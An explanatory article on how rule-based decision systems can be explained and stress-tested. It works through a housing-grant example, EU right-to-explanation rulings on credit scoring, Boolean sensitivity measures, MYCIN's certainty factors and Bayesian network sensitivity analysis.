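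Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues applied the idea to databases in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010). In their example, a user searches a film database for the genres of films by directors named Burton and is surprised to see musicals in the results. Tim Burton directed one, *Sweeney Todd*, but the database also contains musicals by David Burton and Humphrey Burton. One would have to delete both of these other directors before the presence of musicals in the results depended on *Sweeney Todd*, so that film's record has a responsibility of 1/3. Users can exclude records from the possible causes by marking them as beyond doubt. Computing responsibility is fast for some types of query and NP-hard for others.

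Responsibility scores rank inputs only crudely. Ana's pension and income get the same score, although only her pension is enough on its own to make her needy. The full list of contrastive explanations shows the difference, since P occurs in both pairs and L in only one. A high score also doesn't make an input a good target for change. For Eva's refusal, the pension scores 1, while her income and her lack of a dependant score 1/2 each.

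### What companies have to disclose under EU law

People have gone to court to find out why an automated system turned them down. The leading European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

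The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A court in Vienna had to decide what this meant in practice. Its expert thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule over one year, so that the customer could check the information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much, even if the agency claimed a trade secret.

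The CJEU ruled that the customer has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. This right is mainly meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible. The judges decided that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. By that reasoning, a complete trace of a long calculation would not be enough, but the five housing-grant rules might be, since they are short and in plain language.

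The judges suggested telling the customer to what extent "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. Contrastive explanations and counterfactuals do this. For Ben, one sentence about the income limit would be enough. But the judgment permits the Vienna court to accept such a statement without requiring it to, and does not specify which variations an agency should mention, so an agency could mention a change that the customer can't make and omit one that she can. If the agency considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

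Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, had put more emphasis on the method, the criteria and their weights. He wanted the customer to be able to verify that these led to the result, and suggested that anonymous examples of similar cases could help her understand it. Weights suit a scoring formula better than a set of rules. The housing-grant rules assign no weight to having a dependant, which changes the result only if the applicant has a low income and no pension.

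Later rulings have mostly concerned criteria and weights. In 2020, the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse accepted that general information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, was enough. A court in Wiesbaden rejected that view after the CJEU's judgment, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. None of the courts seems to have ordered a company to state what change would have altered a result.

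Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four similar cases against SCHUFA on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes the case of a man who had received a table of his scores. SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The judges decided that listing types of data with ratings from "++" to "--" was not enough. If the man has a right to an explanation, SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at the ratings, how it weights the types of data against one another, and why the scores differ so much.

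But the judges set aside an order requiring SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly", partly because they found this phrase too vague. Chockler and Halpern's measure is one way to make such a phrase precise, though other measures can rank the criteria differently.

The judges also sent the cases back to the lower court, because the right to an explanation depends on whether another company relied heavily on the score. To make such reliance easier to prove, they ruled that courts should presume it if SCHUFA sent a company a score and that company made an unfavourable decision around the same time. SCHUFA can try to rebut the presumption.

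This division of work also makes counterfactuals harder to provide. SCHUFA can calculate how a change in someone's data would affect their score, but it can't tell whether the change would have secured a loan without knowing how the bank uses the score.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but criticizes the judges for granting the right to a detailed explanation only after a score has done harm. Under this ruling, people have no right to find out how SCHUFA weights the data before they apply for a loan, even if they want to know which changes would improve their score.

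## How strongly does the output react when an input changes?

Most rules produce outputs that stay constant over wide ranges of an input and jump where a condition starts or stops being met. Suppose the grant is worth 3,000 a year. Ben gets the full amount at any income below 20,000 and nothing at 20,000 or above, so he would lose the whole grant if he earned 100 more than his current 19,900. Ana can earn any amount and keep hers.

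### Jumps at thresholds

A function f is continuous at x if a small enough change in x changes the output by as little as one likes. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

if |x′ − x| < δ, then |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

Lipschitz continuity is stricter than ordinary continuity, because it requires a constant K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Ben's payment has neither property at 20,000, because an income below that limit, however close, still gets him 3,000 more than an income of exactly 20,000. If the city counts income in whole units, K = 3,000 meets the definition, but this only means that Ben can lose the whole payment by earning one more unit.

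David Parnas argued in the 1980s that reliable software is hard to build because the functions it computes are not continuous. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) trace the problem to branches of the form "if B then P1 else P2", where a tiny change in the input can make the program take the other branch. But they show that many programs with branches are continuous. A sorting program branches on many comparisons, yet if each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1.

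They prove that a branch is continuous by proving that P1 and P2 are continuous and checking that both give the same result wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. One of their examples halves x if x is above 2 and otherwise computes −5x + 11. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so the program is continuous, and the steeper formula gives K = 5. The income limit fails this check because the two branches give payments of 3,000 and 0 at the same point.

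The city could remove the jump by paying 3,000 up to an income of 17,000, then reducing the payment by half of any income above that until it reaches zero at 23,000. The branches would then agree at both limits, and K would be 0.5. Ben would get 1,550, and earning 100 more would reduce his payment by 50. But the housing office would need exact incomes for everyone between 17,000 and 23,000, whereas the old rule only requires it to know which side of 20,000 each income is on.

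Chaudhuri and colleagues partly automated their method and tried it on 13 standard algorithms that were known to be continuous, such as sorting and route finding. The tool proved that 11 of them were continuous and found the best possible K for nine. They accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and recommend the method for parts of a program.

Continuity alone is a weak guarantee. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues point out in *Proving Programs Robust* that eˣ is continuous but not robust, since no single constant K limits the ratio of output change to input change for all values of x.

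An output can also be stable while the reason for it changes abruptly. If the roads on a map get slightly longer or shorter, the length of the shortest route changes only slightly, but the route may be completely different. Similarly, when Ana's income passes 20,000, her grant stays the same, but an engine that derived it from the family rule must now use the pension rule.

### How many inputs matter in one case

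For yes/no inputs, the sensitivity in a given case is the number of inputs that would change the output if reversed one at a time. Ana's sensitivity is 2, because only moving away or having large savings would end her grant. Ben's is 4. Sensitivity doesn't measure how big a change has to be, so Ben's low income would count the same if he earned 5,000.

Three other measures are closely related:

- Block sensitivity is the largest number of sets of inputs, no two of them overlapping, such that reversing all the inputs in any one set changes the output.
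- Certificate size is the number of inputs in the smallest sufficient reason.
- Path length is the number of tests that a decision tree carries out in the case. The longest path in a tree is its depth.

The path lengths in the table are for the six-leaf tree from the first section.

| Case | Sensitivity | Block sensitivity | Certificate size | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
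| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben after his pay rise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pensioner outside the city with savings of 15,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers never fall from left to right for any case of any yes/no function. An input that can change the output by itself counts as a set of one, so block sensitivity is at least as large as sensitivity. A sufficient reason must share an input with every set that can change the output. *Block Sensitivity and Certificate Complexity of Rotation Symmetric Boolean Functions* (Li and Zhang, 2026) also shows this. If several such sets don't overlap, the reason needs a different input for each. The inputs tested along a path through a tree form a sufficient reason, so the path can't be shorter than the smallest sufficient reason.

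Certificate size can exceed block sensitivity. Suppose an award requires any two of three qualifications. For someone who has none, any two sets of qualifications that would change the result overlap, so block sensitivity is 1. But a sufficient reason for the refusal must include two missing qualifications, so certificate size is 2.

A short explanation therefore limits how many single changes can reverse a decision. Ana's reason {R, not S, P} has three inputs, so at most three single changes could end her grant. But a decision can require a long explanation even when no single change would reverse it. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, cites a function by Rubinstein that can be pictured as an alarm with ten rows of ten switches, each row divided into five pairs. The alarm sounds if, in some row, both switches in one pair are on and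 the other eight switches are off. When all 100 switches are off, no single switch can set off the alarm, so the sensitivity is 0. But turning on both switches in any of the 50 pairs would set it off, so every sufficient reason for the silence must include at least one switch from each pair, which makes at least 50 switches.

The same alarm is more sensitive in other cases. If one row has a single pair on and every other switch is off, changing any of the ten switches in that row stops the alarm. For three decades, nobody could rule out functions whose block sensitivity was exponentially larger than their sensitivity in any case. Huang ruled them out by proving that

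bs ≤ s⁴

where s and bs are the highest sensitivity and block sensitivity that the function reaches in any case. The alarm has s = 10 and bs = 50, far below the limit of 10,000. Since earlier work had tied block sensitivity to certificate size and tree depth in a similar way, a function with low sensitivity everywhere must also have fairly short sufficient reasons and a fairly shallow tree.

### Why some case must be sensitive

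Huang's main step concerns a function's degree. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, the housing grant is the polynomial

R × (1 − S) × (L × D + P − L × D × P)

Multiplying this out gives a term with all five inputs, so the degree is 5. Huang proved that s is at least the square root of the degree. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, and sensitivity is a whole number, so at least one applicant must have a sensitivity of 3 or more.

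The proof builds on an idea of Gotsman and Linial. Two cases are neighbours if they differ in exactly one input. Each decision is compared with a parity rule, which outputs "yes" if an odd number of inputs are "yes". The grant decision matches parity in 17 of the 32 cases. A function whose degree equals its number of inputs never matches parity in exactly half the cases, so it either matches parity in more than half or differs from it in more than half.

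Huang showed that any selection of more than half of the 2ⁿ cases includes a case with at least √n selected neighbours. He recorded each pair of neighbours in a matrix as 1 or −1, choosing the signs so that the matrix's square is n times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are therefore √n and the other half −√n. Fewer than half of the cases are unselected, so after their rows and columns are deleted, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. That eigenvalue cannot exceed the highest number of selected neighbours that any selected case has, so some selected case must have at least √n.

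Reversing one input always changes parity, so if two neighbours both agree with the parity rule, their decisions must differ. Ben and four of his five neighbours are among the 17 cases that agree with the rule, so any one of four single changes would end his grant. The fifth neighbour also has a pension, like Ana, and still gets the grant.

### How much an input matters on average

*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) defines the influence of an input as the probability that reversing it changes the output when all possible cases are equally likely. For the grant, this is the share of the 16 combinations of the other four inputs in which reversing the input changes the output.

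| Input | When it matters | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Residence (R) | no large savings, and needy | 5/16 |
| Savings (S) | resident, and needy | 5/16 |
| Pension (P) | resident, no large savings, and not both a low income and a dependant | 3/16 |
| Low income (L) | resident, no large savings, a dependant, no pension | 1/16 |
| Dependant (D) | resident, no large savings, a low income, no pension | 1/16 |

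The influences add up to 15/16. This total influence equals the average sensitivity over all 32 cases, so on average just under one input per case can change the output on its own. In 14 cases no single change alters the output, and in 11 exactly one does. Only Ben's case has a sensitivity of 4.

Influence can guide the construction of a tree. Blanc and colleagues study a method that tests the most influential input first and repeats this on each branch. For the grant, residence and savings tie as the most influential inputs, and the pension comes next, so the method can produce the six-leaf tree from the first section. But for some functions with small trees, the method builds exponentially larger ones if the tree has to match the function exactly.

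### Why small rule sets are stable on average

Average sensitivity is low when each rule has few conditions. Suppose every rule that gives a grant has at most k conditions, all of them inputs, and everyone else is refused. Someone with a grant meets all the conditions of at least one rule and can lose the grant only if one of those conditions changes, so the sensitivity of a granted case is at most k. Reversing a change that ends a grant turns a refusal into a grant, so the refused cases have the same total sensitivity as the granted ones. The average over all cases is therefore at most 2k times the share of cases that get a grant. *Tight Bounds on the Average Sensitivity of k-CNF* (2011) shows that the average is also at most k, regardless of that share or the number of rules. For the housing grant, k is 4.

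Small trees are even more stable. Changing an input can change the output only if the tree tests that input on the path the case follows. Average sensitivity is therefore at most the average path length, which is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves. The six-leaf housing tree has an average sensitivity of 0.94, an average path length of 1.94 and a logarithm of 2.58. A tree with a million leaves has an average sensitivity of at most 20.

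*Every decision tree has an influential variable* adds that if a tree of depth d gives its two outputs about equally often, at least one input has an influence of the order of 1/d or more, so a shallow tree of this kind can't spread its sensitivity evenly over thousands of inputs.

The bound is even tighter for lists in which each rule tests only one input, such as "if not a resident, refuse; else if savings are large, refuse". The housing grant can take this form. Biologists use such functions to model how genes regulate one another. *Bounds on the Average Sensitivity of Nested Canalizing Functions* (Klotz, Heckel and Schober, 2012) proves that the average sensitivity of these functions is always below 4/3. With five inputs, it lies between 5/16 and 21/16.

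Conversely, a function that is stable on average resembles a list of short rules. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026) proves that if the total influence is at most K, some ordered list of rules with at most 2^O(K/ε) conditions each gives the same output in all but a share ε of cases. ChatGPT 6 found the core of the proof, and Filmus and Minzer rewrote it for human readers. The result also holds when inputs are rarely "yes". For example, a warning light that comes on if any of 1,000 rare faults occurs depends on 1,000 inputs, but each of its rules has only one condition.

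This doesn't mean people could read the list. If K is 1 and the list may be wrong in 1% of cases, the exponent is a multiple of 100. Filmus and Minzer show that, in general, the bound can't be improved much. The bound also doesn't limit the number of rules.

### Stable on average, fragile in particular cases

Average sensitivity can hide the cases that matter most. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) gives the example of a function that is 1 only if all n inputs are 1, so each input has an influence of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If a benefit requires applicants to meet all 20 conditions, the average sensitivity is about 0.00004. Yet the sensitivity is 20 in the case where an applicant receives the benefit, because failing any one condition would end it. The average is so low because almost all of the roughly one million possible cases are refusals that no single change could reverse.

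Real applicants are also not spread evenly over all possible cases, as Klotz and colleagues' bounds assume. People who live elsewhere or have large savings probably seldom apply for the housing grant. Suppose that all applicants are residents without large savings, that half have a low income, half have a dependant and 10% are pensioners, and that these three inputs are independent. The average sensitivity is then 2.3 instead of 0.94, and the ranking of the inputs changes too:

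| Input | Influence if all cases are equally likely | Influence among these applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Savings | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Pension | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Low income | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Dependant | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Residence and savings move from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so anyone who publishes an influence score for a real system needs to state which population it refers to.

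### Parity, where every input always matters

A stairway lamp with several switches computes parity. Flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on, so the lamp's state depends on whether an odd number of switches are up. With n switches, the sensitivity is n at every setting of the switches, every switch has an influence of 1, and every sufficient reason contains all n switches.

A program can compute parity in one line by adding up the inputs and checking whether the sum is odd. But if the rules refer directly to the inputs, parity for 20 inputs takes 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each, one for every combination with an odd number of "yes" values. A decision tree needs more than a million leaves.

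Intermediate conclusions make the rule set much smaller. One rule can state that the count is odd after the first input if that input is "yes". For each later input, two more rules state that the count is odd if it was odd before and the new input is "no", or if it was not odd before and the new input is "yes". This takes 39 rules, none with more than two conditions. The limit on average sensitivity for short rules therefore applies only after every intermediate conclusion is replaced with the inputs that define it, so short rules alone don't guarantee a stable output.

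Parity is highly sensitive but predictable, since anyone who knows the rule can tell that flipping one input will flip the output. However, no particular output has a short explanation, because the output remains undetermined if even one input is left out.

Parity is also hard to learn from examples, which is one reason researchers use it to test neural networks. Blanc and colleagues consider a function that is the parity of two inputs out of n. The smallest tree that computes it has four leaves, but neither input on its own is correlated with the output, so a learning program that chooses its tests by correlation may build a tree of exponential size before it does better than guessing. A program that chooses by influence finds the two inputs immediately, because each has an influence of 1 and the others have none.

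### When someone adds a fact

An input can also change when someone adds a missing fact rather than replacing a value. If no rule contains an "unless" condition, new facts can add conclusions but never withdraw existing ones. Default negation, which "unless" conditions use, removes this guarantee. Suppose Ben's file contains no savings figure and the program gives him the grant. If his bank then reports savings of 12,000, the program can derive "excluded", and he loses the grant even though every fact it used before is still true.

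*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) showed that conclusions drawn by default negation follow logically if one reads the database as complete, meaning that its rules and facts cover every way a statement could be true. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (Kowalski) points out that this assumption is built into the program whether or not the people who wrote the rules intended it.

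His examples come from the British Nationality Act 1981, which he and his colleagues turned into a logic program. The Act sometimes requires conclusions that new facts can overturn. It treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a British or settled parent "unless the contrary is shown". The child is therefore a citizen while nobody knows who the parents are, but might not be if someone later identifies them.

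A programmer can easily get this rule backwards by writing a program that treats the parents as not qualifying whenever it can't prove that they do. The program would then deny citizenship to a child whose parents are unknown, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose.

### When a fact is missing

The housing-grant rules treat a missing savings figure as no savings. Other systems set a default value for every input. OpenFisca's *Introducing an input variable*, a guide for people who program benefit rules, explains that a missing number counts as 0 and a missing yes/no answer as "no" unless the programmer sets another default.

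If the housing grant used these defaults, an applicant who entered only that she was a resident with a dependant would get the grant. Her blank income would count as 0, which is low, and her blank savings would not exclude her. But if Ben forgot to mention his dependant, he would be refused. The effect of a blank can also depend on how the question is worded. A blank answer to "Do you live in the city?" would lead to a refusal, but a blank answer to "Do you live outside the city?" would not.

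Programs that control access to computer systems often do the opposite and deny access when a field that the rules need is missing. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows how to set this default. In the housing grant example, it blocks an applicant with no savings figure only if the rule requires savings of at most 10,000. If the rule instead requires that the applicant is "not excluded", the same applicant still qualifies, because Rego, Open Policy Agent's rule language, also uses default negation.

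Kowalski suggests allowing default negation only for conclusions whose definitions someone has explicitly declared complete. The city could apply this idea to its records by letting the program conclude "not excluded" only after an official has marked the applicant's savings record complete. Until then, the program would prompt for the savings figure.

The program doesn't have to ask for every missing answer. If only one is missing, it can try both possible values and ask only if they lead to different decisions. If several are missing, it has to try them in combination. For example, the program can decide whether Ana should get the grant if either her income or her pension is missing, but not if both are.

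## What changes when rules carry degrees of certainty?

A fact can also be known with only partial certainty. The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the MYCIN project. The developers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts the conclusion. A factor of 1 means the evidence proves the conclusion, 0 means it makes no difference, and −1 means it disproves the conclusion. The method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

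### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN applies a rule by multiplying the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's own certainty factor. In an example from Shortliffe, an organism is gram-negative (certainty 1), a rod (0.8) and aerobic (0.6). The rule's factor is 0.8, so the rule supports its conclusion with a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the combined certainty is

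x + y(1 − x)

The second rule closes a share y of the gap that the first one left between x and 1. For example, two factors of 0.5 give 0.75. Two negative factors combine in the same way, with the signs reversed. If one factor is positive and the other negative, the formula used since about 1977 is

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Factors of 0.55 and −0.5 therefore give 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

With certainty factors, the certainty of a conclusion depends partly on how many derivations it has. Suppose the family rule and the pension rule each supported "needy" with certainty 0.7. Ben would be needy with certainty 0.7, but Ana would reach 0.91 because both rules apply to her. A pay rise would lower her certainty to 0.7, whereas under the original rules it would not change the output.

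The result also depends on how the rules are written. A programmer could merge the two rules into one with the condition "a low income and a dependant, or a pension". In ordinary logic this changes nothing, but MYCIN uses only the more certain alternative, so Ana would get 0.7 instead of 0.91. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes this discrepancy as unlikely to matter much in practice.

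### The cut-off at 0.2

MYCIN treats most conditions as met only if their certainty is above 0.2, a value its developers chose by trial. They added the cut-off to keep the program from asking the doctor a series of questions to complete a rule that could barely affect the conclusion.

Suppose the housing office used the same method and Ben had no official proof of address. Three rules, each with a factor of 0.1, treat a library card, registration with a local doctor and a local gym membership as weak evidence of residence.

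| Ben's evidence | Certainty that he is a resident | Residence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Library card | 0.1 | not met |
| Library card and doctor | 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19 | not met |
| Library card, doctor and gym | 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.271 | met |

With two pieces of evidence, the grant rule fails just as it would with none. Adding a third, no stronger than the others, makes the condition true. If the grant rule has a factor of 1 and Ben's other facts are certain, the certainty that he should get the grant jumps from 0 to 0.271.

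The jump can be larger for MYCIN conditions that only test whether a value, such as the identity of an organism, is known. Such a condition counts as completely certain once the best candidate has a certainty above 0.2, so a rule with this single condition and a factor of 0.8 would go from contributing nothing to contributing 0.8.

As with the income limit, a small change at the threshold has a large effect. Ben can compare his income with 20,000, but no single document shows how close he is to 0.2. To see that, he would need the list of rules that support his residence, with their factors. A trace that recorded only that the grant rule failed on residence would leave out the two rules that had succeeded.

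### The flaw in the original formula

MYCIN originally combined the evidence for a conclusion and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the first total to about 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then reduced the result to

0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

This is just below the cut-off, so one rule could cancel any number of others. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, introduced the division for factors of opposite sign. With this change, the same evidence gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.995, and the program no longer has to store two totals for each conclusion.

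*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013) explains why the new formula works better by relating certainty factors to likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Ratios for independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied. MYCIN's revised formula follows exactly if a positive factor x stands for a ratio of 1/(1 − x), and a negative factor −x for a ratio of 1 − x. The supporting rules then have a combined ratio of 1,000, and the contrary rule a ratio of 1/5. Their product is 200, which converts back to a factor of 0.995. With subtraction, 0.999 counted as barely stronger than 0.99, although these factors stand for ratios of 1,000 and 100.

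This reading also fixes a problem with the original definition, under which the order of the evidence could change the result. That definition measured how far evidence moved a probability towards 1 or 0. Suppose a disease has a probability of 40%, and a doctor learns of one finding with a certainty factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5. Heckerman shows that under the original definition the probability ends at 41% if the doctor considers the supporting finding first, but at 76% if the contrary one comes first. With likelihood ratios, it is 53% in either order.

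### Evidence that isn't independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. If Ben's gym accepted his library card as proof of address, multiplying both ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

Clancey illustrated the problem in a 1976 memo with three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain with 0.1, many clouds support it with 0.1, and summer counts against it with −0.9. When all three applied, he thought the answer should be 0.5, because clouds and such a forecast meant more to him in summer, when he expected neither. The formula gave −0.71. The revised formula, introduced a year later, gives −0.88, which is further from his judgement. A better formula can't solve this, because the rules don't record how the facts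 affect one another. Clancey concluded that he needed rules that applied to the facts in combination.

### The 1979 experiment

In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact certainty factors. They rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser and coarser scales, and ran MYCIN on ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They rounded negative factors the same way. MYCIN combined the rounded factors with its usual revised formula, so intermediate results could still fall between these values.

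| Number of intervals | Cases with different organisms | Cases with a different therapy too | Cases with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The therapy changed only in cases where the list of likely organisms also changed. With two intervals, the list changed in nine cases, and the therapy changed in three of those nine. Seven patients, including the other six of those nine, would have received the same drugs as before.

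Among MYCIN rules whose conclusions were not certain, the most common factors were 0.8 and 0.2. Rounding to ten or five intervals leaves both unchanged, so the finer scales were a mild test. With four intervals they become 0.75 and 0.25, and with three, about 0.67 and 0.33. With two, 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, so strong evidence is treated as proof and weak evidence is ignored. Unsurprisingly, most of the organism lists changed at that point.

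*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons for the stability. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and the conditions of a rule were often completely certain, so the program seldom multiplied many uncertain numbers. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so it rarely had to combine factors. One drug can also treat many organisms, so the prescription often stayed the same when the list of organisms changed. A course note called *Sensitivity Analysis* adds that, as a precaution, MYCIN prescribed treatment for every organism whose certainty was above 0.2.

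The exact certainty factors would matter more in longer chains of rules. If three rules in a row have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, a starting fact known with certainty gives the final conclusion a certainty factor of only 0.196. Raising the first factor to 0.41 brings the result to 0.201, past the cut-off. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, thought that MYCIN probably succeeded despite its theoretical flaws because its chains were short and its hypotheses simple. He expected the method to do worse in many other fields.

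The experiment is good evidence that MYCIN's prescriptions did not depend on finely tuned certainty factors, at least in these ten cases. Its diagnoses were less stable, so a doctor who read the trace could have found the same prescription based on different organisms.

Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, used certainty factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 so that small clinical observations could add up to more than 0.2. In emails from 1976, Clancey argued that even large changes to a factor did not affect which rules succeeded, as long as the factor stayed above 0.2. Below that value, he expected the way evidence accumulated to matter a great deal. Yu replied that the meningitis rules were certainly sensitive to their factors.

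The 1979 experiment can't settle this. Rounding did change the small factors. With five intervals, for instance, 0.05 becomes 0 and 0.15 becomes 0.2. But Clancey and Cooper changed all the factors at once, so some of the changes could cancel out, and the published counts don't show whether any of the ten cases depended on a total close to 0.2. In a case that didn't, changing the weak evidence slightly would have had no effect. Ben's evidence of residence does depend on such a total, so raising the factor for his library card from 0.1 to 0.12 would bring his first two documents to 0.208 and meet the condition.

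Clancey and Cooper also varied only the numbers in the rules, not the patient data. Their results therefore don't show how the prescriptions would have changed if a laboratory had reported a different Gram stain result, or if a doctor had been less sure of an answer.

### What a certainty factor tells the reader

A trace with certainty factors shows which evidence counted for more. But readers can easily mistake a factor for a probability. Adams gives an example with two hypotheses, using the original definition of a certainty factor. Evidence raises the probability of the first from 80% to 90%, which closes half the gap to certainty, so its factor is 0.5. The same evidence raises the second from 20% to 80%, which closes three quarters of the gap, so its factor is 0.75. A doctor who picked the hypothesis with the higher factor would pick the less probable one.

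Some of MYCIN's certainty factors also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. One rule suggests treating burned patients for the bacterium Pseudomonas, although several other organisms can infect burns. The developers gave Pseudomonas extra weight because its infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. A factor could also be low because the rule's author doubted the rule. The trace shows the same kind of number in each case, so a doctor can't tell whether a factor of 0.2 reflects a weak association or the author's doubt.

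### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network also reasons with uncertain evidence, but it uses ordinary probabilities throughout. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows show which variables directly influence others, and a table of probabilities for each variable. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) uses a small network about a fire alarm. A fire or tampering can set off the alarm, the alarm makes people leave the building, and someone may then report that people are leaving. Fire also causes smoke.

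Suppose there is a report but no smoke. The network then gives tampering a probability of 0.50 and fire a probability of 0.03. If an expert thinks that tampering should have a probability of at least 0.65, a program called SamIam calculates which single changes to the tables would achieve this. It finds two:

- raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to at least 0.036
- lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to at most 0.0047

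No change to any other single number in the tables would be enough. SamIam can work this out exactly because the probability of any set of observations is a linear function of each number in the tables, so the probability of tampering given the observations is a ratio of two linear functions. Finding all such changes takes about as long as one ordinary calculation with the network. Chan and Darwiche's *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* extends the method to changes in several numbers at once.

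They also prove a limit that holds for every network. The odds of an event with probability p are O = p/(1 − p). If one number in the table of a yes/no variable changes its odds from O(x) to O′(x), the odds of any result y satisfy

|ln O′(y) − ln O(y)| ≤ |ln O′(x) − ln O(x)|

Doubling the odds of one table entry can at most double or halve the odds of any result. Raising the probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 multiplies its odds by about 1.85, so the probability of fire must stay between 0.016 and 0.053. The exact new value is 0.021. The limit also shows that small absolute errors can have large effects when the table entry is close to 0 or 1 and the result is not.

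MYCIN has no comparable limit because it uses a cut-off. In Ben's example, the change from 0.1 to 0.12 makes a failed condition succeed. A Bayesian network has no cut-offs between its steps, but anyone acting on its result still has to decide what probability is high enough.

A network's calculation doesn't follow a chain of rules, which is a drawback for the reader. In the fire example, the tables give tampering a probability of about 0.40 if someone reports people leaving and nobody has checked for smoke. Learning that there is no smoke raises it to 0.50. No arrow connects smoke with tampering, but the absence of smoke makes fire less likely, which leaves tampering as the better explanation for the report. In MYCIN, someone would have had to write a rule for this step, and the trace could then print it. The network takes the step without such a rule, so there is no rule to show the reader.

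Heckerman suggests displaying each piece of evidence with the amount by which it changed the belief. The medical program GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA did this with the logarithms of likelihood ratios, which a reader can add up. But the sum is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent in the sense described above. They are not independent in the fire network, where the absence of smoke changes the belief in tampering by an amount that depends on whether anyone has reported people leaving.

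## How can a whole rule system be tested for its response to changed inputs?

In their 1979 experiment, Clancey and Cooper changed the numbers in MYCIN's rules and kept the patients the same. Someone testing a finished system usually keeps the rules and changes the inputs instead. A computer can run all 32 combinations of inputs for the housing grant, but 30 yes/no inputs allow more than a billion, and an input such as income has far more than two values. When there are too many combinations to run, a tester has to pick a few cases or prove something about all of them at once.

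### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test starts from one case and reverses each input in turn. For Ana, this takes six runs, including one with her actual data. Only two of the changes, moving away and having large savings, end her grant, so a tester could conclude that her income, dependant and pension don't matter. The grant would also end if she lost her pension and her income were no longer low, but changing one input at a time can't show this.

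The same six runs can also miss a serious mistake in the program. Suppose a programmer leaves out the condition that applicants must be needy, so every resident without large savings gets the grant. All six runs still give the right answer, because Ana remains needy after any single change. But Eva, who has an income of 20,300 and neither a dependant nor a pension, would wrongly get the grant.

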